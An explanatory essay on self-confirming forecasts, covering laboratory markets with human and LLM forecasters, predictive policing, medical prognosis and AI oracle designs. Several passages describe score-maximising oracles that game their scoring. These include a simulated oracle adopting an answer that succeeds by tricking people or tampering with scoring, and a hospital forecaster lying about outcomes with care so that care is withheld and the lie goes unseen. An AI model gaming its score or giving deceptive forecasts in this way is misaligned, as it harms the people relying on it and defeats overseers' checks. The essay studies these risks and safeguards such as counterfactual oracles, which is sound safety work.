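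Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced much of the disagreement to different assumptions about training. If the system learns from a fixed set of past questions and answers, its forecasts can't change those answers, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably stay as Maxwell described. If developers let it announce forecasts and then score it on what follows, training will favour a version that finds self-confirming forecasts, because that version will score better. Maxwell accepted this but regarded it as a different design, closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions.

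Abram Demski, who invented the Predict-O-Matic, doubted that the distinction was so clear. He imagined a person who keeps asking the machine what they will do and tends to do what it predicts. The person's behavior becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behavior becomes more regular still. Together they gradually reach a self-confirming forecast, although neither is aiming for one.

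Maxwell had offered a prize for a clear account of how a predictor without self-awareness could go wrong. The winning entry, from a commenter called Bunthut, needs only a crude belief about "the metal box on your desk", which is the machine itself, though the machine doesn't know this. Suppose the machine believes that the box always makes the self-confirming forecast that leads to the most paperclips. A user asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a century. The machine reasons that this depends on how carefully the user protects them, which depends on the box's forecast. The lower the announced chance, the more the user will rely on paper copies, and the more paperclips the user will need. The machine therefore expects the box to announce the lowest self-confirming chance. If the box announces that chance, it will be accurate, so the machine gives it as its own answer, which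 makes its belief about the box true.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes more ways to reach a self-confirming forecast. A machine might believe that an infallible predictor exists, and keep revising its account of the future until that predictor's forecast matches the later events. Or it might simulate a predictor that simulates another predictor, and so on, until the innermost one runs out of computing power. Each layer then forecasts the response to the forecast of the layer inside it, so the updating is repeated within a single calculation. If the innermost layer of a charity forecast produced 50%, the next three would produce 65%, 68.8% and 69.7%.

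These arguments make self-awareness a poor test of whether a predictor is safe, but they don't show that such beliefs are likely. In reply to a reader, Maxwell conceded that the revision process might not always reach a self-confirming account.

### What historical data leave open

Finnveden's fixed set of past questions has its own drawback. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein consider a system that learns from historical data, where its forecasts had no effect on the outcomes. Such a system could learn to predict what would happen without the forecast, to report an honest belief that allows for the forecast's effect, or to maximize its score. All three strategies would give identical answers throughout training, but on the charity appeal they would give 60%, 70% and 80% respectively.

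Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect a system to report honestly rather than maximize its score. Both require estimating the probabilities, but maximizing the score also requires calculating what to say, which brings no benefit during training. An honest system would have no preference between two self-confirming forecasts, say 80% and 30%, whereas one that maximized the quadratic score would choose 80%.

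The data also don't determine whether a system would care only about the current question or about its record over all questions. If it cared about its whole record, it could give less accurate forecasts now to bring about easier questions later. A system that minimized its total error might even try to discourage people from asking questions. A system might also judge a forecast by its expected score when announced or by its actual score once the result is known. If it used the actual score, it would have a reason to help an earlier forecast come true if it got the chance.

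Hudson and Treutlein call a system consequence-blind if it ignores all effects of its forecasts, and they consider consequence-blindness the ideal for safety. They expected that it would not arise by default, and knew of no training method that would make it more likely. They were more hopeful that systems would optimize only for the current question, but knew of no way to guarantee that either.

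### Experts with a reputation to protect

Human experts rarely work under a formal scoring rule, but a record of correct forecasts brings them clients and trust. In 2026, the legal scholar Saul Levmore considered experts influential enough to move capital markets, using the investor Warren Buffett as his example. If Buffett buys a stock, others copy him and the price rises, which makes his choice look right, at least until the company reports its earnings.

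A warning can instead undermine itself. Levmore imagines Buffett announcing that he avoids private equity (investment in companies not traded on a stock exchange) because it is overpriced. Some investors withdraw their money, and the value of private equity firms falls, as predicted. But with less to invest, the firms choose only their best prospects, so their later returns rise and the warning looks mistaken.

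Suppose private equity firms can choose among ten equally large projects, with returns of 12%, 11%, 10% and so on down to 3%. If they fund all ten, the average return is 7.5%. An expert forecasts 7.5%, so half the money leaves and the firms fund only the best five, which return 10% on average. The forecast was right for the market before the money left, but it is too low when checked against the result. A forecast of 9% would be self-confirming if it left enough money for seven projects, since the best seven return 9% on average.

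An expert who cares about reputation therefore has a reason to announce 9%, or to say nothing, even while believing that returns would be 7.5% if nobody reacted. Levmore notes that investors can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good forecaster because the forecasts changed what happened. He expects the effect to fade where the same situation recurs often enough for investors to learn from it. The effect would be hard to confirm in market data, because many other things affect returns and the risks of young companies are hard to measure.

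## What do experiments and real prediction systems show?

The donor's recipient and the newspaper editors correct their forecasts by a fixed rule. Economists at the University of Amsterdam have tested how people actually forecast in laboratory markets where the price depends on the participants' forecasts.

### Two markets with the same equilibrium

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two such markets. In 2003 they paid 78 people, mostly students, to forecast the price of a good for 50 rounds. The participants worked in 13 groups of six. Each round, a computer calculated the price from the group's average forecast, f:

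- With positive feedback (seven groups), the price was 60 + (20/21)(f − 60).
- With negative feedback (six groups), it was 60 − (20/21)(f − 60).

The computer then added a small random amount, usually less than 1. The first rule imitates a share market, where traders who expect a high price buy more and push the price up. The second imitates a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price grow more, and the larger harvest pushes the price down.

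The feedback slopes are 20/21 and −20/21, or about 0.95 and −0.95. The formula s/(1 − β) gives 60 for both markets, so 60 is the only self-confirming forecast in either. Economists call it the fundamental price. Participants knew the direction of the feedback but not the formula, and they could not see each other's forecasts.

In the negative-feedback groups, prices swung widely at first but came close to 60, in most cases well before round ten. In the positive-feedback groups, the forecasters agreed with each other almost at once, but not on 60. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) shows one group whose forecasts converged on about 30 within two or three rounds. Prices in most of the positive-feedback groups drifted slowly above and below 60, and in two groups they seemed to hover above it.

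### Why a shared mistake can last

When the slope is 20/21, a forecast that the whole group shares misses the price by only 1/21 of the forecast's distance from 60. Participants earned the most for a perfect forecast, less as the squared error grew, and nothing if the error was above 7. The table leaves out the random amount.

| Forecast shared by the group | Price, positive feedback | Share of maximum pay | Price, negative feedback | Share of maximum pay |
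|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.4 | 96% | 88.6 | 0% |
| 45 | 45.7 | 99% | 74.3 | 0% |
| 57 | 57.1 | almost 100% | 62.9 | 30% |
| 60 | 60 | 100% | 60 | 100% |

A positive-feedback group that agrees on 30 forecasts only half the fundamental price, yet each member loses just 4% of the possible pay. If the group agrees on 50, its forecast error is about 0.48, slightly less than the standard deviation of the random amount. Its members would need many rounds to notice that their forecasts were consistently a little too low.

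Actual earnings fit this calculation. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) report in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* that nearly all participants earned close to the maximum in both kinds of market. In every positive-feedback group, at least four of the six forecasters had come within 5% of the price by round 4. The negative-feedback groups did not all reach that accuracy until round 8, although their prices ended up much closer to 60.

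A participant in a positive-feedback group who worked out the fundamental price would have gained nothing by being the only one to forecast it. Suppose five members forecast 30 and the sixth forecasts the fundamental price of 60. The average is 35 and the price is 36.2, so the sixth member is off by almost 24 and earns nothing. The best forecast for that person is 31.7, close to everyone else's. In a negative-feedback group, the best forecast when the other five forecast 30 is about 80.5, which pulls the average back towards 60.

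### People do not simply repeat the last price

If everyone forecast the latest price, convergence would be equally fast under positive and negative feedback. In both markets, the distance from 60 would shrink by about 5% a round, so a group that started at 30 would still be 2.6 away after 50 rounds. The real groups converged much faster under negative feedback, while under positive feedback many of them reached 60 and then moved away again.

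Under negative feedback, repeating the latest price soon looks like a bad idea. A group that forecasts 30 sees a price of 88.6, and if it then forecasts 88.6, it sees a price of about 33. In one group that Heemeijer and colleagues describe, most members were forecasting roughly the average of past prices and forecasts by the third round. This works very well because the midpoint between 30 and 88.6 is 59.3. It is the same half-step correction that damps oscillating forecasts in the linear examples.

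Under positive feedback, repeating the latest price works well from the start, and extending the latest trend works even better. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that the average strength of trend-following in the original data was 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. In a simplified version of this rule, forecasters who see the price rise from 40 to 43 add 0.67 of that rise to the latest price and forecast 45. The price is then 45.7, so the trend continues and the rule seems to work. If the price rises from 58 to 61, the same rule gives a forecast of 63 and a price of 62.9, which carries the market past its fundamental value.

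Positive feedback also magnified individual mistakes. In one group, an extreme forecast in round 7 sent the price far off course, and by the time it returned, all but one of the forecasters were following the price. Similar outliers in the negative-feedback groups moved the price only briefly.

Even at a slope of 0.95, the fundamental price still had some influence. Most positive-feedback groups crossed 60 several times, and their swings tended to shrink. Heemeijer and colleagues thought that these markets might converge if the experiment ran for longer. The results show that 50 rounds of well-paid correction may not be enough for forecasts to settle at the fundamental price.

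### Stronger and weaker feedback

In *When speculators meet suppliers*, Bao and Hommes (2019) studied an experimental housing market. When the supply of houses was fixed, participants followed trends, and prices bubbled and crashed sharply. Supply that responds to prices adds negative feedback, which partly offsets the positive feedback from speculators. In *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab*, Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues (2025) report that this kind of market is unstable at a slope of 0.95, but that participants quickly learn the fundamental price at a slope of 0.7.

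Hennequin and colleagues then tested a more complicated market with 234 participants, who forecast the prices of two goods at once. In one version, the price of the first good was

0.65 + 0.725 × its own average forecast + 0.225 × the other good's average forecast,

and the same rule, with the goods swapped, gave the second price. If everyone raised both forecasts by 1, both prices rose by 0.95, so the strength of the feedback was 0.95. The fundamental price of each good was 13, and forecasts could range from 0 to 100.

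At a feedback strength of 0.7, prices from round 11 onwards were on average about 5% away from the fundamental price of 13. At 0.95, with the same fundamental price, the average distance was 219%, or about 28 units. A moderate increase in feedback therefore kept prices from settling near the fundamental price.

At a strength of 1.1, some groups went to the upper limit of 100, others went to zero, and the rest kept oscillating. This is the closest laboratory parallel to Armstrong's two donors, because groups facing identical rules ended up at opposite ends of the range. Chance and individual behaviour contributed a lot. In one group that seemed to have settled at 100, a participant suddenly entered a very low forecast, perhaps out of boredom, and the price fell as the others reacted.

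Standard theories of learning and the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues both predict that prices will settle whenever the strength is below 1. With people making the forecasts, prices were less stable than that. Hennequin and colleagues fitted a model of switching between forecasting rules to their data, and its simulated prices become unstable at a strength of roughly 0.85. Stability also depends on the sign of the links between the goods. In a version where a higher forecast for one good lowered the other's price, prices were only about 14% from the fundamental value at a nominal strength of 0.95.

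### Bubbles that confirm themselves

Participants in these two-good markets had to forecast two rounds ahead, which makes it easier for a wrong belief to last. An earlier experiment from 2008, which Hommes also helped to run, used the same timing for a single asset. It paid an average dividend of 3 per round while savings earned 5% interest, so its fundamental price was 3/0.05, or 60. The price in each round was

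(average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05.

The slope is 1/1.05, again about 0.95. If everyone always forecasts 60, the price is always 60. But if everyone expects a price of 165 next round, the current price is (165 + 3)/1.05, or 160. If everyone then expects 170.25, the next price is 165, as forecast. The gap between the price and 60 can start at any size and grow by 5% a round, so infinitely many self-confirming paths are consistent with the same dividend and interest rate. Forecasts of continued growth fail only when something stops the growth. In the laboratory, that was a hidden cap of 1,000 on forecasts.

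*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) reports that bubbles, meaning prices above 300 for at least three rounds in a row, formed in five of the six groups of people in this market. Peak prices averaged about 790 across the groups, or 13 times the fundamental value. Most of the bubbles grew faster than 5% a round, so participants were extending trends rather than following one of the exactly self-confirming paths.

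Hennequin and colleagues note that other researchers have found bubbles in groups of up to 100 people. A larger group reduces the effect of any one person's mistake, but it doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake.

### AI forecasters in the same markets

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues later repeated the comparison of positive and negative feedback, replacing the students with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. With negative feedback, the GPT-4 markets reached the fundamental price in 10 to 15 rounds and the GPT-3.5 markets in about 25. With positive feedback, the GPT-4 markets quickly settled slightly above that price, while the GPT-3.5 markets had large, slow price swings.

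The GPT-3.5 agents explained each forecast in writing, which gives some evidence of how one bubble ended. In round 39, an agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further, but entered a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. The price stopped rising, and the other agents eventually lowered their forecasts too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the agent's explanation and its forecast to the randomness built into the model's answers. The bubble apparently did not end because any agent noticed that the asset was overpriced.

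Results also depended on how much of their own earlier output the agents could see. GPT-4 agents that could see only their latest reasoning failed to converge in either market, even though they had the full record of past prices. Agents that could see their last three or five answers did converge.

Saxena and colleagues put 15 newer models into the 2008 asset market. Each run again had six agents and 50 rounds, and the instructions gave the dividend and the interest rate. When all six agents used the same model, the results fell into three groups:

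- GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 or very close to it throughout.
- Four models, including o3 and Qwen3-14B, formed a bubble in every run, and a fifth did so in 40% of runs.
- The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

More reasoning did not always bring the market price closer to the fundamental price. Qwen3-14B's forecasts produced bubbles with reasoning turned on and none with it turned off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need forecasters capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend, but not so capable that they calculate the fundamental price and stick to it.

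The most capable models didn't stick to it when trading with other models either. Saxena and colleagues ran a market 50 times with one agent from each of six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half the runs, and only chance differed between runs, since the rules, models and dividend stayed the same. In 12% of the runs, the market was fairly calm for 25 rounds before a bubble formed.

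To see why, the researchers placed a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. In each case, the added agent began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash also tried to predict the other agents' forecasts. It averaged 535 points a round out of a possible 1,300, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, but made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini made them smaller and earned only 320.

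A forecast of 60 is accurate in a market of Gemini-3-Flash agents because all of them forecast 60, so its accuracy does not depend only on knowing the facts. Among trend-followers, a forecaster rewarded for accuracy does better by following the trend too, and the price moves further from a value the forecaster has already worked out correctly.

### False popularity in a music market

In all these experiments, the researchers chose how the price would respond to forecasts, but in a later music experiment, people's own tastes and reactions determined the outcome. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, invited 12,207 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

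Some visitors saw no information about popularity, so their downloads showed how appealing each song was on its own. Others saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Listeners can treat a download count as a forecast of whether they are likely to enjoy a song, although it is not strictly one.

After an initial period, Salganik and Watts divided the visitors who saw counts into separate groups. One group continued to see the true numbers. In two others, the researchers reversed the ranking once by swapping the counts of the most and least popular songs, the second and second from last, and so on. From then on, every new download in a group added to that group's counts, so real behaviour could gradually correct the false numbers.

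The false counts were self-fulfilling for most songs. Songs that began with falsely high counts tended to become truly popular, and songs with falsely low counts tended to stay behind. But the inverted ranking as a whole was not self-fulfilling, partly because the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The final rankings in the inverted groups matched the songs' appeal less closely than those in groups shown the true counts. The false ranking also led visitors to download fewer songs overall.

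A song can recover only if it attracts downloads faster than its rivals while it still looks unpopular. Suppose a good song starts with a false count of 10 downloads and a weak one with 130. If the good song gains 60 downloads for every thousand visitors and the weak one gains 40, the good song catches up after 6,000 visitors. If the false counts sway visitors enough to reverse those rates, the good song falls further behind. The best songs may have been the only ones to recover because their appeal outweighed their low position.

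An earlier experiment on the same kind of website also suggests that outcomes depend partly on the facts, here the songs' quality, and partly on feedback. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had 14,341 people in eight separate groups choose among songs, with no false counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. The same song could succeed in one group and fail in another, depending on which songs the first few visitors happened to choose.

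These results support a weaker version of Armstrong's claim. Feedback largely determined how popular ordinary songs became, but quality still mattered for the best and worst songs. It would be hard to separate the effects of feedback and quality using only the final counts. Salganik and Watts could do so only because one group saw no counts and another saw true ones.

### Patrols that follow their own records

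Police forces that use crime records to direct patrols have no such comparison groups. Ensign and colleagues model how crimes that officers find attract further patrols, using a version of the urn, a standard device in probability theory. Each recorded crime is a ball in its area's colour. A ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes, and each crime the officer finds adds another ball of that colour.

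In the earlier example, where officers had a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and 11% in area B, all patrols eventually went to B. B's lead compounds because an area's record grows in proportion to both its crime rate and its share of the existing record. The speed of the shift depends on how much the crime rates differ. Suppose each area starts with 100 recorded crimes and officers make 100 visits a day, and ignore chance variation. After more than four years, B's record will reach 10,000 and A's about 6,600, so A will still receive 40% of patrols. If the chance of finding a crime in B were 20% instead of 11%, A's share would fall to 9% in about a year and a half, although its crime rate would justify a third of patrols. When crime rates are similar, the model's long-run result is a poor guide to the first few years.

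Ensign and colleagues also worked out a correction. Police find more crime where they patrol more, so the correction discards some of the crimes found in the areas they patrol most. A crime that officers find in one area is recorded with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols.

Suppose A currently receives 20% of patrols and B receives 80%. In 1,000 visits, officers find 20 crimes in A and 88 in B. The correction keeps 80% of the crimes from A, or 16, and 20% of those from B, or 17.6. Their ratio is 10 to 11, the same as that of the true crime rates. The record therefore gradually approaches this ratio, and patrols settle in proportion to the true rates. The method changes only the data that go into the prediction software, so a police force could use it without knowing how the software works.

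The correction can remove the effect of unequal patrols, but not other distortions. If officers find crimes more easily in one area because more of its residents spend time on the street, the record will still overstate crime there.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published predictive policing algorithm to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was similar in both groups. Lum and Isaac then simulated extra patrols in the places the algorithm selected, assuming they would find 20% more crime there, and the algorithm's forecasts for those places rose.

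### Forecasts of death

Unlike the officers in the patrol model, doctors can cause the event that a forecast predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of medical forecast. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to return to hospital soon after going home, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return, which makes the forecast look wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the forecast look right.

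*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients and still do well on a common test of accuracy. In one example, a model predicts survival for people with advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them low forecasts, and doctors may withhold radiotherapy to spare them the burden of treatment. But fast-growing tumours can also respond best to radiotherapy, so these patients may have gained the most from it.

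In this invented example, two groups of 100 patients all receive radiotherapy at first, and a model learns their chances of surviving for six months. Doctors then stop treating anyone with a forecast below 60%.

| Tumour | Forecast | Survival before doctors used the model | Survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Slow-growing | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Twenty-five more patients die, yet the model appears to improve. Researchers often test such models by picking one patient who survived and one who died, and checking whether the survivor had the higher forecast. Counting ties as half, the survivor has the higher forecast 63% of the time before doctors use the model and 75% afterwards, because withholding treatment has made the two groups easier to tell apart.

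A calibration check would reveal the change, because only 25% of patients given a 50% forecast now survive. But the hospital might conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it. The new model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 25% chance of survival, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and 25% survive. The forecast is now self-confirming and passes both tests. The new data no longer show that these patients would have a 50% chance with treatment.

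Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model is useless for deciding on treatment if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it. If the same forecasts fit the outcomes in both periods, using the model has not changed those outcomes. The retrained cancer model, for example, fits the data from before and after its release because patients with fast-growing tumours were already going without radiotherapy.

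Doctors can create the same loop without a statistical model. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors judge whether the brain is likely to recover. If they think recovery is unlikely, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then almost always dies, so nobody finds out whether the judgment was correct.

In *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis with mortality after cardiac arrest*, Elmer, Torres and colleagues (2016) estimated how often this matters. They studied 4,265 adults in North America who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were alive an hour after admission. Guidelines advised doctors to wait at least 72 hours before withdrawing life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. But doctors had withdrawn it sooner from a third of the patients who died in hospital.

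The researchers matched these patients with similar ones whose treatment had continued. They used the matched patients' results to estimate that 26% of those whose life support ended early would otherwise have survived to leave hospital, and that 16% would have survived in fairly good condition. If a doctor predicts death for 100 such patients and life support ends early, the prediction is right for nearly all of them. By this estimate, it would have been right for only 74 if treatment had continued. If the estimate holds across the United States, early withdrawal is associated with about 2,300 deaths a year, including those of almost 1,500 people who might have made a functional recovery.

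These numbers depend on how well the matching worked. Doctors at the bedside may have seen signs of severe brain damage that the data did not record, in which case the true chance of survival was lower than 26%. But some of the matched patients may have had life support withdrawn after 72 hours, and if any of them would have survived with longer treatment, 26% is too low.

### Measurements and models

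The four bodies of evidence differ in which part of the loop researchers observed and which part they supplied themselves.

| | What researchers measured | What they set, assumed or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory markets | How people and AI models forecast | How the price responds to forecasts |
| Music website | Downloads with true counts, false counts and no counts | The false starting counts |
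| Predictive policing | Past crime records | Where patrols go and what they find |
| Medical prognosis | Withdrawals of treatment and deaths | How many patients would have lived with treatment |

Only the music experiment shows how people behaved both with the information and without it. In the laboratory markets, the fundamental price is certain because the experimenters chose it, but feedback in real markets may be weaker or of a different kind. The runaway patrols are a mathematical result that nobody in these studies observed in a police force. The deaths after cardiac arrest are real, but it is uncertain how many of them the forecasts caused.

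## How can forecasts be kept from setting their own answer?

Armstrong compared four designs for an oracle by simulating how each would do with the same audience. In every round the oracle forecasts a number x between −5 and 5, an outcome follows, and the oracle's loss is the squared difference between the two. The average outcome is

- 2x + 2 if x is −1 or less
- x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is 1 or more.

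Two forecasts are self-confirming, −2 and 4. The first repels nearby forecasts because the slope there is 2, and the second attracts them because the slope there is about −0.83. Individual outcomes also vary around the average by an amount that depends on the forecast. Their standard deviation is 0 for forecasts up to −2.5, 1 for forecasts above that and up to 1, and equal to the forecast above 1. A forecast of 4 is therefore right on average but often misses by 4 or more.

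Armstrong made one exception to these rules. A forecast of 2.5 always gets a loss of zero, to represent an answer that succeeds by tricking people or tampering with the scoring. Under the ordinary rules its average loss would be about 8.9.

### Three oracles that learn from announced forecasts

The first oracle ignores its own influence. It starts with a random number and then, for 10,000 rounds, announces the average of the outcomes so far. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it ended at 4, and in the rest it hit the lower limit of −5 and stayed there. About 70% of the range lies above −2, where updating leads upwards, so the split mostly reflects the random starting value. The final loss was 16 at the upper value and 9 at the lower one, both higher than in the early rounds, when the oracle had learned almost nothing.

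The second oracle can give only 11 answers, the whole numbers from −5 to 5. It tries them in turn for 1,000 rounds and then keeps the one with the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in the rest. These two answers tie with a loss of 1. A forecast of −2 is right on average, but it still has a loss because the outcomes vary. When the oracle forecasts −3, the outcome is always −4, so the forecast is always off by 1.

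The third oracle works the same way but has 101 answers, spaced 0.1 apart. It found −2.5, the best legitimate answer, with a loss of only 0.25. But it also found 2.5, which has no loss, and from then on it announced only that answer.

The short list protected the second oracle only because 2.5 wasn't on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest limiting an oracle to answers that people already believe to be safe. They warn against using several such oracles to get around the limit. Two oracles that each send one of 32 harmless short messages can produce 1,024 combinations, some of which may be harmful. A short list also leaves the forecast's influence in place. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely possibility would make it likely.

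### An oracle that learns only when nobody hears it

The fourth design is a counterfactual oracle. In each round, the simulation has a one in ten chance of replacing the oracle's forecast with zero before anyone reacts. The oracle learns only from the rounds where this happens, and in those rounds the average outcome is 1, whatever it had forecast. It soon settled on 1. The trick at 2.5 gave it no advantage, because the trick works only if people hear the forecast.

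| Oracle | Final forecast | Average outcome when people hear it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence (69.3% of runs) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Ignores its influence (30.7%) | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| 11 answers (50.3%) | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 11 answers (49.7%) | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| 101 answers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 1 is correct for rounds in which nobody hears it, but the average outcome is 2 when people do.

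Armstrong and O'Rourke had proposed the design for a very capable system that might manipulate its users. If people are going to read the answer, the system shuts down first and gets no reward. If they aren't, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Because nobody reads the answers that are scored, the system can't raise its score by influencing the outcome, and it does best by honestly forecasting what happens when nobody reads the answer. Armstrong later concluded that the design doesn't need a system that pursues rewards, because a program that only predicts the next item in a sequence can be trained the same way.

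Wei Dai gives a plainer description in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The oracle learns from ordinary examples, and a random draw decides which ones after the oracle has answered. As long as the oracle can't predict the draw, it can't behave well in training and differently the rest of the time.

In a small test, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors heard a forecast, the profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-confirming. The network's error fell to zero in the rounds when nobody heard its forecasts, but not in the other rounds, where the formula implies that its mean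 squared error would level off at about 19.

### What a counterfactual forecast tells its user

A counterfactual forecast estimates the default outcome, which repeated updating loses. It works very well with Armstrong's perverse donor. If the donor gives the original £1,000,000 whenever the forecast is withheld, the oracle learns to forecast that amount. When the donor hears the forecast, he gives £999,999, so the recipient keeps almost the whole gift and the forecast is off by £1 in every round.

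But the forecast still affects people who hear it. A newspaper with a counterfactual oracle would print a 12% chance of bank failure every month, instead of a forecast that drifts to 25%. Each month 17.2% of the banks would fail, so a depositor who took the 12% at face value would underestimate the danger.

Whether a forecast should account for its own influence depends on why people want it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want the forecast to prove wrong, because they intend to prevent the harm. They need to know what would happen if nobody were warned. But a depositor deciding whether to leave money in the bank needs to know how likely the bank is to fail after the newspaper publishes the forecast.

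Heitzig objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual forecast knows its premise is false, so the answer describes a world the reader isn't in. He thinks people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer. In *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong had similarly conceded that a counterfactual answer might not mean anything real to us.

His remedy was for users to decide in advance what they would do if they didn't see the answer. Suppose a funder is deciding which of many research teams to support. The funder commits to picking two teams at random whenever the answer is withheld, funding both for a year, and comparing their work. The oracle then forecasts which team would most reliably beat a randomly chosen rival, and the funder can use that forecast in the rounds when it is visible. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking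 whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is withheld.

These commitments can have drawbacks. In the withheld rounds the funder spends a year's money on two random teams, and the oracle learns nothing from the rounds in which people use its advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which forecasts are withheld only inside the system's model of the world, so real users always get an answer. The forecasts then depend on how well the model represents a world without them, and there are no real withheld rounds to check the model against.

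### When a withheld forecast gets out anyway

People may behave unusually because an answer is missing. Hudson and Treutlein expect users who are refused an answer to rephrase the question and ask again. The oracle then answers the new version and people act on it, so the oracle has influenced the outcome used to score its first answer. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke had ruled out asking a second oracle the question after the first one's answer is withheld. If the first oracle predicts that this will happen, its best forecast accounts for the public's reaction to the second oracle's answer.

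The same problem arises without deliberate repetition if several organisations run their own oracles. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody sees its own answer, but people still see the other's. The only forecasts consistent with each other are self-confirming.

The charity appeal shows how large the effect can be. Without a forecast, 60% of appeals succeed, and after a forecast of x the chance is 52.5% + 0.25x. Suppose two websites each have a counterfactual oracle and each withholds its forecast in a random tenth of rounds. When the first website withholds its forecast, donors can still read the second website's nine times out of ten. If both oracles settle on the same forecast v, it must satisfy

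v = 0.9 × (52.5% + 0.25v) + 0.1 × 60%,

which gives 68.7%. That is close to the self-confirming 70% and far from the default of 60% that each oracle was built to find. With more websites, it would be rarer still for donors to see no forecast at all.

A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the oracles could avoid this by sharing a random draw. If both websites withheld their forecasts in the same rounds, each oracle would learn the correct 60%. The competitors would have to agree to this, as would anyone else whose forecasts donors read, such as human experts.

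Asking the oracle to imagine a world without oracles doesn't solve the problem either. Hudson and Treutlein argue that people in that world would want an answer and build an oracle to get one. If they couldn't, their world might be too different from ours for the forecast to be useful. Hudson and Treutlein suggest instead that the oracle could predict what would happen if people read the output of a much simpler forecaster with fixed answers.

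Armstrong's simulation already does something like this by replacing withheld forecasts with zero. If it had replaced them with 3, the counterfactual oracle would have settled on about 4.3 instead of 1. Whoever chooses the replacement therefore has some of the influence that the design takes away from the oracle.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Many forecasts affect the outcome only through a decision that somebody makes after hearing them. The forecaster can then give a separate forecast for each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives the example of Covid-19, where a forecast of many infections may lead the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them. A conditional forecast gives the expected number of infections with distancing and the expected number without it. If the forecast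 affects infections only through the government's decision, each number has one correct value, whatever the forecaster announces. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home without being told to, the correct values depend on what the forecaster announces.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. As with the school's cutoff, no single forecast can be correct for these patients. A forecaster that maximizes its score would announce 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the extra care. This would bring the forecast as close as possible to the outcome, but more patients would die because they wouldn't get the extra care.

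Giving two conditional forecasts, 90% without care and 20% with it, solves the first problem. Both numbers stay correct whatever the hospital does, and the hospital can see that care is better.

Giving a separate forecast for each action creates another problem if the forecaster cares only about its score, because the hospital can check only the forecast for the action it takes. With honest forecasts, the hospital provides care and the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that 95% of patients die even with care, the hospital withholds care and never discovers the lie. The forecast that 90% die without care is accurate, and the average squared error falls to 0.09.

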